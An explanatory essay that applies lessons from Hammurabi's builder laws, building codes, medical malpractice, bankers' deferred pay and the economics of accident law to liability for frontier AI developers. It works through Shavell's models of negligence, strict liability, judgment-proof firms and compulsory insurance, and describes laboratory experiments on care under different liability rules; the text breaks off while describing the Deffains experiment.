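# What building codes, medical malpractice and bankers' pay can teach about liability for AI developers

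## The question and the three fields it draws on

Liability for AI developers concerns whether, and on what terms, companies that build AI systems must pay when those systems hurt people. Courts have only begun to hear such cases, so most knowledge of how to make people careful with others' safety comes from older fields. Construction, medicine and banking have long records, and each relies mainly on a different method of encouraging care.

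In all three fields, the person who chooses how much care to take collects the gains from the activity, while much of the harm from carelessness falls on someone else. A contractor who pours a thinner foundation saves money, and the family living upstairs bears the risk for decades. A banker who earns a bonus on bad loans usually keeps it when the borrowers stop paying. Economists use the term externality for harm that one party's decision causes to others and that the decider does not bear, such as factory smoke that makes the neighbours ill. Home buyers and patients are not quite outsiders, since they deal directly with the builder or doctor and could in principle bargain for more care, but they cannot see how much care they are getting.

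### The legal terms

Safety regulation means rules that people must follow before or during an activity, whether or not anyone is harmed. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of the economics of accident law, gives the example of a state that requires factories to install smoke arrestors. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, as when a factory compensates a farmer whose crops its smoke has killed. Governments could also tax risky conduct, but Shavell describes regulation and liability as the two main tools in practice.

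Tort law lets people sue for harm done to them outside a contract. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of the US Congress, gives the example of a patient suing a surgeon who amputated the wrong leg. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges built much of it case by case. The primer lists three purposes: compensating the injured, deterring harmful conduct, and punishing wrongdoers. A rule may reliably compensate victims but do little to make anyone more careful, and for AI developers deterrence is the harder question.

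Under negligence law, people are liable only if they took less care than the law requires, as when a driver kills a pedestrian while looking at a phone. The person suing must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a legally recognised injury in a reasonably foreseeable way. Courts judge the defendant against a standard of care, which is the level of precaution the law requires. Drivers must take reasonable care, while doctors must, according to the Congressional Research Service, act with the care and prudence that prevail in the medical community.

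Under strict liability, a person or firm is liable for the harm it causes, however careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a neighbour whose dynamite blasting sends rubble into a passer-by and a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off someone's hand. Both neighbours are liable even if they took every reasonable precaution. Courts reserve this rule mainly for unusually dangerous activities. A modified form covers defective products, where the injured person must prove a defect but not carelessness. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack in the glass. When the complaint is about a product's whole design, though, most American courts now weigh risks against benefits, which is closer to a negligence test. Sharkey also notes that courts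 have not applied strict liability to professional services, including those of physicians, engineers and architects.

Punitive damages are money a court awards on top of compensation, to punish or deter. Someone who does $3,000 of damage to a neighbour's fence out of spite may owe much more than the $3,000 they might owe for doing it carelessly.

### The builder's rules in Hammurabi's laws

The idea that a builder should answer for a fallen house is nearly four thousand years old. King Hammurabi of Babylon had a collection of some 275 laws carved on a stone pillar in the eighteenth century BC, and several concern builders. The Ancient History Sourcebook reproduces them in L. W. King's translation. A builder earned two shekels for each sar of surface (roughly 36 square metres). Against that fee stood these penalties:

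- Law 229: if the builder does not construct the house properly, and it falls and kills the owner, the builder dies.
- Law 230: if it kills the owner's son, the builder's son dies.
- Law 231: if it kills the owner's slave, the builder gives a slave in return.
- Law 232: if it ruins goods, the builder replaces them all, and rebuilds the house at the builder's own cost.
- Law 233: if the walls seem about to topple, even in an unfinished house, the builder makes them solid at the builder's own cost.

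The first three penalties match the harm, down to the rank of the victim. The last two look much more modern. Law 233 applies before anyone has been hurt, and law 235 gives the buyer of a boat something like a one-year warranty. If the boat leaks and is damaged within the year, the shipbuilder must take it apart and rebuild it watertight.

Law 229 punishes the builder with death only if the house was not properly built, so it is not pure strict liability. Under law 218, a physician who makes a large incision and kills the patient loses both hands, and King's text does not mention how skilfully the physician worked. Given that penalty and a fee of ten shekels for a successful operation, a surgeon had good reason to turn away the sickest patients. Doctors and lawyers still argue over whether liability has this effect.

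Nobody knows whether these rules made Babylonian houses safer. After twenty years of study, Roth writes in *Mesopotamian Legal Traditions and the Laws of Hammurabi* (1995) that she does not know what such collections meant to the judges of the time. She reads the pillar partly as a political monument that reminded conquered cities whom they served. Scribes went on copying the text as a school exercise for more than a thousand years, but no surviving court record from Mesopotamia explicitly cites the laws, and many judgments contradict them. The laws are good evidence that people had the idea early, but not of its effects.

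### Hidden risk and "skin in the game"

The best-known modern defence of the builder's rule comes from Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, and the philosopher Constantine Sandis. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (Taleb and Sandis, 2013) calls it the best risk-management rule ever. Their version leaves out the condition that the construction was improper, so it is stricter than the original.

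Their argument starts with the builder, who always knows more about the house than the client does and can most easily hide a saving in the foundation. An inspector is of limited help, because it is easier to hide a risk than to find one. Past performance is also a poor guide in fields such as finance, where rare extreme events account for most of the total gain or loss (statisticians call such distributions fat-tailed). In these fields, a long run of good years is little help in predicting a bad one.

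The next step concerns pay. Suppose an operator takes a share of the profit in every good period, pays nothing in a bad one, and loses the job at the first bad one. In the simplest version of the model by Taleb and Sandis, the operator's expected total pay is approximately

γ × G × F / (1 − F)

where γ is the operator's share, G the average gain in a good period, and F the probability that a period is good. The last part, F / (1 − F), is the number of good periods to expect before the first bad one. The size of the loss appears nowhere in the formula.

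An invented example shows why that matters. A fund manager keeps 10 percent of gains. One strategy earns $10 million in four years out of five and loses $10 million in the fifth, so investors gain $6 million in an average year. The manager can expect four good years and $4 million in pay before the first loss. A second strategy earns $10 million in nineteen years out of twenty and loses $400 million in the other. Investors now lose $10.5 million in an average year, but because the losses are rarer, the manager can expect nineteen good years and $19 million before the first one, nearly five times as much as under the first strategy. Taleb and Sandis add that success attracts more money to manage, so the amount at risk tends to be largest just before the collapse. Their example is IndyMac, an American mortgage lender that failed in the subprime crisis.

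From this they conclude that anyone whose actions may harm others, even with low probability, should be exposed to some of the damage. The exposure need not be to the same kind of harm. They cite the Talmud's reading of "an eye for an eye" as a rule about monetary compensation, and they count a surgeon's lost reputation as exposure where patients can see the mistake. Exposure changes what people choose, and over time it removes those who choose badly, as crashes eventually remove reckless drivers from the road.

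Taleb and Sandis call their rule necessary but concede that it may not be sufficient, since a chief executive who misjudges risk can gamble even with a large stake in the company. Two other limits seem at least as serious. First, they present the rule as a private bargain that needs no state ("I buy your goods if you use them"), but a pedestrian hit by a falling façade never had the chance to bargain with the builder. Second, a builder can lose no more than his life and a company no more than its assets, so beyond a certain point a larger disaster doesn't increase what they stand to lose. Economists call a party in that position judgment-proof and treat the problem as a central difficulty in their formal models of liability.

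### Construction, medicine and banking today

Modern construction relies on safety regulation. A building code is a set of minimum technical requirements, such as those for structure, fire safety and wiring, that a city, state or country adopts as law. The builder typically submits drawings to a public authority and waits for a permit. Inspectors visit at fixed stages, for instance before concrete covers the reinforcing steel and makes it impossible to check. In many places nobody may move in until the authority has approved the finished building. Some rules also give a private party a role. Shavell describes an architect who must sign a statement that a hotel will not collapse in an earthquake, and who can keep the hotel closed by refusing. Liability supplements these rules, since owners can sue over defects that the inspectors missed.

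Medicine relies on negligence law. Licensing boards decide who may practise, but no inspector watches doctors operate, and a patient's care depends largely on the doctor's judgment. When treatment goes wrong, the patient can sue for malpractice and must prove that the doctor fell below the professional standard and so caused the injury. Other doctors testify about what that standard was. A patient who wins recovers medical costs and lost earnings, and often a sum for pain and suffering, which some American states limit by law. An insurer usually pays, so the threat of a suit affects the doctor indirectly, through premiums, months of litigation and damage to the doctor's reputation.

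Bonus reform in banking changes the incentives of individuals within the firm. Liability often falls only on the company, because an employer is generally liable for harm that its employees do in the course of their work. By the time the company is held liable, the person who took the risk may have left with several years of bonuses. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in Europe and elsewhere required banks to defer part of senior staff's bonuses for some years, often in shares, so that the bank could cancel the unpaid part if losses or misconduct came to light. Clawback goes further and takes back money already paid. The European Union also capped bonuses at a multiple of salary, which reduces the banker's reward if a gamble succeeds but does not change what the banker loses if it fails.

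| Field | Who decides | Who bears the harm | Main lever | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | Builders, engineers, architects | Owners, occupants, passers-by | Safety regulation through building codes, with liability behind it | Before and during construction; liability once a defect appears |
| Medicine | Doctors and hospitals | Patients | Liability for negligence | After an injury |
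| Banking | Executives and traders | Shareholders, creditors, taxpayers | Control of pay: deferral, clawback, limits on bonuses | Contract terms apply from the start; the bank withholds or reclaims money years later |

### Frontier AI developers and the test for transfer

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A handful of firms dominate the field, according to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their products rest on foundation models, which developers first train on enormous amounts of data, including much of the text on the internet, and then improve with further training. An older, narrow model might steer a car or diagnose a disease, while a single foundation model can write software, answer customers, assist with research and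 carry out its own plans on a computer. That breadth matters for the comparison, because someone writing a building code knows what kind of object the code will cover.

The basic problem still looks familiar. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, describes it as an externality, because training and releasing these systems creates risks that developers do not bear, some as serious as helping terrorists who want a biological weapon. Evidence can also be hidden from victims, as a builder's foundation is. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that wants strict liability for frontier developers, argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence about design, training and safety choices sits inside a few laboratories. There is also a practical reason to look at other fields. Tort law applies to a new technology automatically, before any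 legislature acts, and Ramakrishnan considers advance regulation of foundation models so weak that tort law governs them largely by default. Judges who must apply old rules to new facts, and the people trying to persuade them, reason by analogy.

Writers' conclusions tend to follow from the analogy they choose. The Future of Life Institute likens frontier development to blasting, storing explosives and handling toxic chemicals, which are already subject to strict liability. Sharkey prefers the analogy of medicines, where a regulator reviews the product before sale and lawsuits reveal dangers that the review missed, which supports using both regulatory review and lawsuits for AI. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) looked to nuclear power, according to Weil, who disagreed with it. It suggested as a possible model the American Price-Anderson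 Act of 1957, which limits what nuclear operators owe after an accident and requires them to insure up to that limit, alongside strict safety rules.

Weil's objection shows how to test such a comparison. He argues that capping liability is tolerable for nuclear plants because regulators know how to write rules that keep a plant safe. Nobody can yet write rules that would make an AI system safe at any level of capability, so he thinks this reason for a cap does not apply to AI. His premise is open to doubt, since rules could reduce the danger without removing it. But his approach is right, because a lesson from another field transfers only if the conditions that made it work there are also present in AI.

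Building codes depend mainly on engineers being able to specify in advance what makes a wall stand, and on inspectors being able to check it. Malpractice law requires an identifiable victim and injurer, accepted practice to compare the conduct with, and losses that someone can pay. Deferred bonuses work only if bad results become known before the deferral period ends. Whether AI development meets these conditions is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between a chatbot that gives one person dangerous advice and a model that helps cause a mass-casualty attack.

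The test also applies to legal history. Sharkey takes confidence from how American courts handled the motor car. Before *MacPherson v. Buick*, a landmark case of the early twentieth century, only the dealer who had bought a defective car from the manufacturer could sue the manufacturer over it. Afterwards, an injured driver or pedestrian could sue too. The change shows that judges can extend liability to a new technology, but not whether carmakers built safer cars as a result.

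## What economic theory says about rules, liability and firms that cannot pay

A carmaker that must compensate injured pedestrians has a financial reason to add a safety feature only if the feature costs less than the claims it prevents. Since the 1970s economists have built a theory of liability on that comparison. They usually assume that people know the odds and choose whatever costs them least on average. Real people often don't, but the assumption helps economists predict where each legal rule will work and where it will fail.

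### How much care is worth taking

The basic model has an injurer, who can take care, and a victim, who can do nothing to prevent the accident. Let x be the cost of the injurer's care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm an accident does. Probability times harm gives the expected harm, which is the average over many repetitions. The total cost to society is

x + p(x) × h

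and the best level of care makes this sum as small as possible. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives an example in which an accident does 100 of harm:

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Injurer's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 6 |

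Moving from no care to moderate care costs 3 and prevents 5 of expected harm. Moving from moderate to high care costs another 3 and prevents only 2 more, so moderate care is best even though high care would mean fewer accidents. If care can vary smoothly, the best level for society is where the last dollar spent on care reduces expected harm by one dollar.

Without liability, the injurer bears only the cost of care and so takes none. Under strict liability, the injurer also pays for every accident, so the injurer's costs equal society's and are lowest with moderate care. A negligence rule also leads the injurer to take moderate care if the court sets the standard at that level. An injurer who takes no care then faces 15 in expected damages, while one who takes moderate care spends 3 and owes nothing. High care costs 6 and brings the injurer no further benefit.

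American judges arrived at a similar test before economists. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of loss times the size of the loss. Few judges actually do this calculation, but Shavell thinks they mostly weigh risk against inconvenience by a sense of fairness and reach roughly the results the formula would give.

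Under strict liability, a court needs to know only how much harm occurred. Under negligence, it must also find out what the injurer did, what more care would have cost and how much good it would have done. Courts cannot assess some kinds of care, such as how often a driver glances at the rear-view mirror. Shavell gives research and development as another example. A negligence rule gives injurers no reason to take such care, whereas strictly liable injurers gain from anything that prevents accidents. But under strict liability, victims who expect full compensation have less reason to take precautions of their own. Courts can deal with this by refusing or reducing damages for careless victims.

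Mistakes by courts also matter more under negligence. In the table, meeting the standard cuts the injurer's expected cost from 15 to 3. If the court may misjudge how careful the injurer was, it can be worth taking more care than the standard requires. Shavell shows that this can push care above the best level, which is one theoretical explanation for defensive medicine.

### How much of the activity takes place

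The number of accidents depends on how carefully people do something dangerous and on how often they do it, which economists call the activity level. In a continuation of Shavell's example, the injurer takes moderate care each time, at a cost of 3, and still causes expected harm of 10. Each repetition is worth less to the injurer than the one before.

| Times | Total benefit | Cost of care | Expected harm | Net benefit to society | Injurer's net benefit under negligence |
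|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 3 | 10 | 27 | 37 |
| 2 | 60 | 6 | 20 | 34 | 54 |
| 3 | 69 | 9 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 4 | 71 | 12 | 40 | 19 | 59 |

Society does best if the injurer stops after the second time, since a third adds 9 of benefit and 13 of cost (3 for care and 10 in expected harm). A strictly liable injurer bears the whole 13 and stops. Under negligence, an injurer who meets the standard of care owes nothing for accidents, so the injurer compares the 9 with only the 3 spent on care and goes ahead a third time, leaving victims to bear the expected harm.

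How much this matters depends on how much harm remains after proper care. The remaining harm is small for mowing a lawn but large for blasting rock, and this difference is the main economic argument for keeping strict liability for unusually dangerous activities. A court could in principle ask whether the defendant should have been blasting at all, but it would need to know how much the blasting was worth and what the alternatives were.

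For a company, the activity level is the quantity it sells, and liability affects that quantity through the price. Under strict liability the price includes the expected harm, so customers buy less of a dangerous product than under negligence, where the price includes only the cost of care. Customers who understand the risk to themselves will pay less for a dangerous product even without liability, but victims who are not customers have no such influence on the seller.

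### When to regulate and when to rely on lawsuits

We have assumed so far that the injurer can pay and the victim will sue. In practice neither is certain. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) includes both among four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. The other two are who knows more about the risk and what each system costs to run.

Liability leaves the decision about care to the person doing the activity, so it works best when that person knows most about the danger. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives the example of a man chopping down a tree in his backyard, who can judge the danger to his neighbour's garage better than any regulator could. But a regulator may know more about how to pasteurise milk, or about risks that only epidemiologists can detect.

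The case for regulation is stronger when a single accident, such as a hotel fire or a dam collapse, could cause more harm than the owner can pay for. It is also stronger when those responsible may escape suit because the harm appears decades later, has several possible causes, or is spread so thinly that no victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. The usual standard of proof can make escape more likely. Suppose a factory's pollution causes 40 percent of the cases of a certain cancer in a town, and nobody can tell which ones. A court that requires proof that the factory more likely than not caused each case will never hold it liable. Shavell describes an alternative called proportional liability, under which the factory would pay 40 percent of the damages in every case. Its expected payments would then match the harm it causes, provided the court can estimate the percentage.

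Liability tends to cost less to administer than regulation, because courts become involved only after harm, while inspectors must also visit safe sites. But lawsuits are expensive, which reduces this advantage. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Insurance would compensate people more cheaply, so the case for liability depends largely on whether it prevents accidents.

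Shavell argues that the law fits this pattern, with lawsuits governing everyday accidents and regulators handling pollution and food safety. The fit is loose, and he acknowledges that interest groups also shape regulation. The fit is better evidence that the four considerations are sensible than that legislators have struck the right balance.

Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, add a reason for regulation that applies even when everyone can pay and every victim sues. Two barges are about to collide, and either could prevent it by changing course. If one crew does so, neither is liable, so each has a reason to leave the effort to the other. A fine for breaking a navigation rule removes this temptation, because the crew pays it whether or not the barges collide. They assume an ideal regulator, free from pressure by the industry it oversees.

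### Why using both usually works better

Shavell's model of the joint use of regulation and liability explains why most dangerous activities face both. Parties differ in how much harm their accidents would cause. Each party knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only how harm is distributed across parties and must set one standard for everyone. In the numerical example, the harm ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, and ideal spending on care ranges from about $69 to about $92.

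If the regulator acts alone, the best standard is $86.12, which suits a party that could do the average harm of $55,000. Less dangerous parties spend too much and more dangerous ones too little. Liability adjusts better to the individual case, because a party that could do more harm has more to lose. But everyone spends too little if victims may not sue or the injurer's assets may not cover the damages. The result depends on how serious these two problems are:

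| Injurer's assets | Chance that the victim sues | Better tool if used alone | Best standard if used together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the first row, a standard of $70 affects only parties that could do less than about $13,000 of harm, because fear of lawsuits makes everyone else spend more than $70. The regulator can therefore set a lower standard than it would without liability, which spares the safest parties needless expense. In the last row, the threat of liability is so weak that it would lead even the most dangerous party to spend only about $80, so the standard alone determines everyone's care. At the other extreme, if injurers can always pay and victims always sue, regulation is unnecessary. Shavell proves that between these extremes, using both regulation and liability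 is better than using either alone.

The same model shows why complying with a regulation should not always protect an injurer from liability. Because it could be held liable, a party in the first row that could do $80,000 of harm spends about $89 on care, more than the $70 standard requires. If compliance protected it from lawsuits, it would spend only $70. The regulator would have to raise the standard for everyone to make up for this, and the safest parties would bear the cost.

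Such a defence would do little damage to safety in some cases. In the last row, it would not change how much care anyone takes, although victims would lose their compensation. Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something about the danger that the parties do not. If the danger is lower than they fear, liability alone may already make them too careful, and the best standard falls to zero. If it is much higher than they believe, the standard alone may have to determine how much care they take.

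### Firms that cannot pay

Suppose a judgment-proof firm has $10 billion in assets and runs an operation with a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. A $200 million precaution would cut the chance to 0.5 percent. Expected harm would fall from $1 billion to $500 million, so the precaution would save society $300 million on net.

Because the firm can lose at most $10 billion, the precaution reduces its expected payment under strict liability only from $100 million to $50 million. The precaution costs $200 million, so the firm declines to take it. If the possible harm were $1 trillion, the precaution would be worth ten times as much to society but would still save the firm only $50 million.

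In general, a firm with assets y that are smaller than the harm h chooses its care to minimise

x + p(x) × y

when society would want it to minimise x + p(x) × h. The firm stops spending when the last dollar reduces its own expected payment by a dollar, which happens sooner the smaller y is. In the example, the firm would need more than $40 billion in assets before the precaution paid for itself.

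A negligence rule does somewhat better here. If the court would treat the precaution as part of the standard of care, a firm that takes it avoids liability altogether. The firm then compares $200 million with 1 percent of its assets, and takes the precaution if those assets exceed $20 billion. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, proves that this advantage holds generally in the basic model. But the firm with $10 billion still wouldn't take the precaution, and the rule requires a court that knows which precautions the firm should have taken. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, find that in more realistic versions of the model negligence may even produce less care than strict liability. They also point out that a legal cap on damages acts like a limit on assets. With a $10 billion cap, a firm worth $100 billion would make the same choice as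 the firm in the example.

Limited assets also affect the activity level. Even with the precaution, the operation costs society $700 million on average: $200 million for care and $500 million in expected harm. Without the precaution, the firm's expected liability is $100 million. If the operation would earn $300 million before these costs, the firm goes ahead, although society would be better off without it.

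### Firms that choose to have little to lose

The example assumed that the firm had $10 billion, but owners decide how much money to leave in a company. If they pay themselves $9 billion in dividends before an accident, and victims cannot recover it, the firm's expected liability falls from $100 million to $10 million. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (Van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) models such choices. In the model, firms raise money from shareholders, decide how much to spend on safety, pay out profits and go bankrupt when an accident costs more than the firm is worth. Firms worth less than the cost of the largest possible accident choose a higher accident rate than is best for society.

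The economist T. Randolph Beard had raised an objection in 1990 that also bears on the model: a firm close to insolvency might take too much care. His reasoning was that accident victims cannot later claim money the firm has spent on safety, so safety costs the firm slightly less than its price. In the worked example, this discount is worth about $1 million on a $200 million precaution. Van ’t Veld and his co-authors reply that sensible owners would pay out spare cash at once rather than leave it in the firm for victims to claim. A dollar spent on safety would then cost the owners a full dollar in dividends. This reply applies to firms financed entirely by shareholders.

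Their real-world example is oil shipping. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for spills. Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced that they would send less oil to the United States in ships they owned or managed. A Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, and so carry the liability, for at least 10 cents a barrel. Some shipowners prepared to divide their fleets into single-ship companies. Such companies owned 29.6 percent of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5 percent in 1991. Because the Act came near the end of that period, these figures cannot show how much of the rise it caused, but they fit the idea that owners arrange their companies with liability in mind.

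Stricter liability can therefore change which firms do the dangerous work, because small companies can escape more of the cost through bankruptcy, which gives them an advantage over larger rivals. Whether the public gains from liability depends partly on how the cost of preventing accidents varies with firm size, and van ’t Veld and colleagues conclude that imposing liability is a gamble under some conditions.

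### Minimum assets, compulsory insurance and regulation

One remedy is to bar firms from a dangerous activity unless they hold a minimum amount of assets. In the worked example, a requirement slightly above $40 billion would make the precaution worthwhile under strict liability and stop the owners from paying that money out. But asset requirements also exclude some firms that ought to operate. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. A small company might be willing to pay that expected cost but fail a $2 million asset test. Shavell therefore finds that the best requirement is always lower than the full harm.

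Compulsory insurance excludes fewer firms, because a firm needs only enough money for the premium. It has to be compulsory because firms with few assets have little reason to buy full cover. If the firm did not take the precaution, a fair premium for $100 billion of cover would be $1 billion, but without insurance the firm would expect to lose only $100 million. The other $900 million of the premium would pay for harm that would otherwise fall on the victims.

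Whether the insured firm takes more care depends on what the insurer can observe. If the insurer can check whether the precaution is in place, it can set the premium at $500 million with the precaution and $1 billion without. The firm then saves $500 million in premiums by spending $200 million, so it gains as much from the precaution as society does. If the insurer cannot check, the premium is the same either way and the precaution saves the firm nothing.

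| Firm's situation | Expected cost without precaution | Expected cost with precaution | Gain from $200m precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, $10bn in assets | $100m | $50m | $50m |
| Full insurance, insurer can check care | $1bn | $500m | $500m |
| Full insurance, insurer cannot check care | $1bn | $1bn | $0 |

The third row is worse than the first. Suppose better staff training would also halve the risk, but for only $20 million. The uninsured firm would pay for it, because it would save the firm an expected $50 million of its own money. The fully insured firm would not if its insurer couldn't tell well-trained staff from badly trained staff. Shavell makes the same point with an electric utility worth $200 million that must carry a $1 billion policy for a nuclear plant. An insurer can easily confirm that a safety device exists, but has much more trouble verifying how people behave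 every day.

Partial insurance can also weaken care because paying the premium leaves the insured with less to lose. Someone with $200,000 who has $500,000 of cover against a possible $1 million judgment will still lose everything after an accident. But after paying a $30,000 premium, that person has only $170,000 to lose, and so slightly less reason to be careful.

Requiring liability insurance can improve decisions about whether to take part in an activity, even if insurers cannot observe how much care people take. In one of Shavell's examples, an activity has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 100, however careful people are. Two-thirds of people would gain 5 from it and the rest would gain 15. Since the expected harm is 10, only the second group should take part. Requiring full insurance, which costs 10, keeps out the first group and admits anyone in the second who can afford the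 premium. To deter the first group with an asset test, the state would have to require assets of 50, which would also exclude people in the second group who have less than that.

When insurers can observe care, Shavell proves that the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement. When they cannot, either may be better, depending on whether improving care or discouraging the activity matters more. These models assume that insurers are always willing to sell cover at a fair price and always able to pay claims, which may not be true of an insurer asked to cover $100 billion.

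Regulation does not depend on the firm's assets, because it requires the firm to take the precaution before operating. The regulator must know that the precaution exists and works, and be able to check that the firm has taken it. Regulation also leaves the activity level too high, because a firm that complies does not pay for the harm that remains.

Lawmakers can instead extend liability to someone with more money and some control over the firm, such as a parent company, a main contractor or a lender. As with insurance, this improves care most reliably when the other party can see what the firm is doing. Lawmakers can also use criminal penalties. Prison can deter people who have no money to lose, but it is costly to impose. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance rather than requiring it, apparently for fear that it would make people careless.

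### Punitive damages and the multiplier

When injurers sometimes escape liability, courts can make up for it by charging more to those they do hold liable. If the harm is h and the chance of being held liable is q, the award should be

h / q

Suppose a company does $10 million of harm and has a one in four chance of being held liable. An award of $40 million makes its expected payment $10 million, equal to the harm. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only where the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. That would include a firm that dumps toxic waste at night but not one that causes a public explosion. This reasoning gives little weight to how reprehensible the conduct was or how rich the defendant is, both of which the law usually emphasizes. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed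 a version of punitive damages for AI developers.

The multiplier stops working when the firm cannot pay the multiplied award. The firm in the worked example has $10 billion in assets and a one in four chance of being held liable, so its expected payment can match the harm only up to $2.5 billion. If it does $5 billion of harm, the award would be $20 billion, but the firm can pay only $10 billion. Its expected payment is therefore $2.5 billion, half the harm. If it does $100 billion of harm, the award would be $400 billion, but its expected payment would still be $2.5 billion.

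Some economists doubt that courts need the multiplier. *Deterrence and Damages*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that other remedies can almost always deter equally well, often with much smaller awards. Shavell's first table shows how this can happen under negligence. Moderate care costs 3 and removes all liability, while a careless injurer has a 15 percent chance of an accident. Any award above 20 therefore makes care worthwhile, although the harm is 100. Ordinary compensation would still deter careless injurers even if only one in four had to pay. This works only if courts judge care accurately, and strict liability offers no such margin, because careful injurers also have to pay.

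Large awards against a company may also have little effect on the people who made the decision. Polinsky and Shavell point out that shareholders and customers often bear the cost, while the employees at fault receive no greater punishment.

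## Laboratory experiments on liability and pay rules

Economic models of liability predict that people who owe nothing for accidents will spend nothing to prevent them. This prediction is hard to check in real firms, because outsiders rarely see how much care a firm takes. Experimenters instead pay volunteers to play the role of the firm. The volunteers can give up some of their earnings to protect someone else. The experimenters set different rules for different groups and observe every choice.

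### Care under strict liability and negligence

In an early experiment, *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents* (Kornhauser and Schotter, 1990), participants chose how much to spend on preventing accidents over 35 rounds. In theory, strict liability and a well-set negligence standard should produce the same care, but in the experiment they did not. Under negligence, participants met the standard and hardly changed their behaviour, while under strict liability they spent too much in the early rounds and too little in the late ones. One likely reason is that a negligence standard specifies how much care to take, while under strict liability people have to work it out for themselves.

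In that experiment, the injurer paid damages but no other participant lost money, and there was no group without liability to compare with. *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013) added victims who could lose money and a group without liability. The researchers recruited 192 students at the University of Jena in Germany, and 180 of them earned a place in the main experiment by adding up numbers, which was meant to make the money feel like their own. Each injurer started with 40 units, worth about €6.70. Each round had a 5 percent chance of an accident that would wipe out everything a paired victim owned, and the injurer could pay 1 unit to cut that chance to 1 percent.

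The students played two sets of five rounds. They all decided as if they were the injurer and learned which role they had only at the end of each set. Sixty students played under each legal rule. For half of them, the victim owned 30 units, which the injurer could always repay. For the other half, the victim owned 50 units, which the injurer could never repay in full. The table gives the average share of decisions in which students paid for safety.

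| Rule | Prediction | Victim owns 30 | Victim owns 50 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0% | 47% | 53% | 50% |
| Strict liability | 100% | 68% | 64% | 66% |
| Negligence | 100% | 69% | 72% | 70% |

Both liability rules increased care by 16 to 20 percentage points, while theory predicted an increase of 100. The difference between the two rules was small enough to be due to chance. Much of the shortfall from the prediction comes from the first row, where people paid to protect a stranger half the time even though they had nothing to gain.

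Liability seems to have mainly changed the behavior of the less generous participants. Without liability, students who rated themselves as more selfish invested less in safety, but Angelova and colleagues found no such pattern under either liability rule. The share of students who almost never paid for safety fell from 27 percent without liability to 8 percent under strict liability and 10 percent under negligence.

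They leave open why care stayed so far below 100 percent under liability. One reason may be that injurers gained little by taking care. When the victim owned 30 units, a strictly liable injurer who paid 1 unit for safety saved 1.2 units in expected damages, an average net gain of 0.2 units a round, or about three euro cents.

### Injurers who cannot pay in full

Participants who could not fully compensate the victim took about as much care as those who could. The experiment's design made this result likely, so it offers little reassurance about judgment-proof firms. An injurer facing a 50-unit loss still had at least 35 units to lose. The precaution cut the expected payment by 4 percent of that, or at least 1.4 units, which was more than it cost. Under strict liability, the precaution stops paying for itself only when the injurer has less than 25 units, and no participant had that little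 when making a decision.

The firm with $10 billion in assets in the earlier example was in a very different position, because its $200 million precaution saved it only $50 million. The Jena result supports the narrower prediction that people with enough at stake take care even if the harm exceeds what they own.

*Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules* reports an experiment in which two firms jointly caused harm and might be unable to pay their shares. Each could invest to reduce the harm. Insolvency did lead to too little investment, and the better way of dividing liability depended on the firms' relative solvency. Together, the two experiments fit the theory of judgment-proof firms.

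### Liability that victims can enforce only half the time

Real victims often fail to identify the injurer or to prove their case. In *Laws and Norms*, Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet (2019) tested how people behave in such cases, with 196 participants in Québec and Strasbourg. In each of 20 rounds, the computer put participants into anonymous groups of four. Each participant chose between a harmless action that earned 6 units and a harmful one that earned 14, 16, 20 or 22 units, determined at random. The harmful action cost each of the other three members 4 units, 12 in total.

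At 14 or 16 units, the harmful action left the group worse off, because the injurer's extra 8 or 10 units were less than the loss of 12. At 20 or 22 units, the group was better off. A good rule would discourage the harmful action in the first two cases and permit it in the other two.

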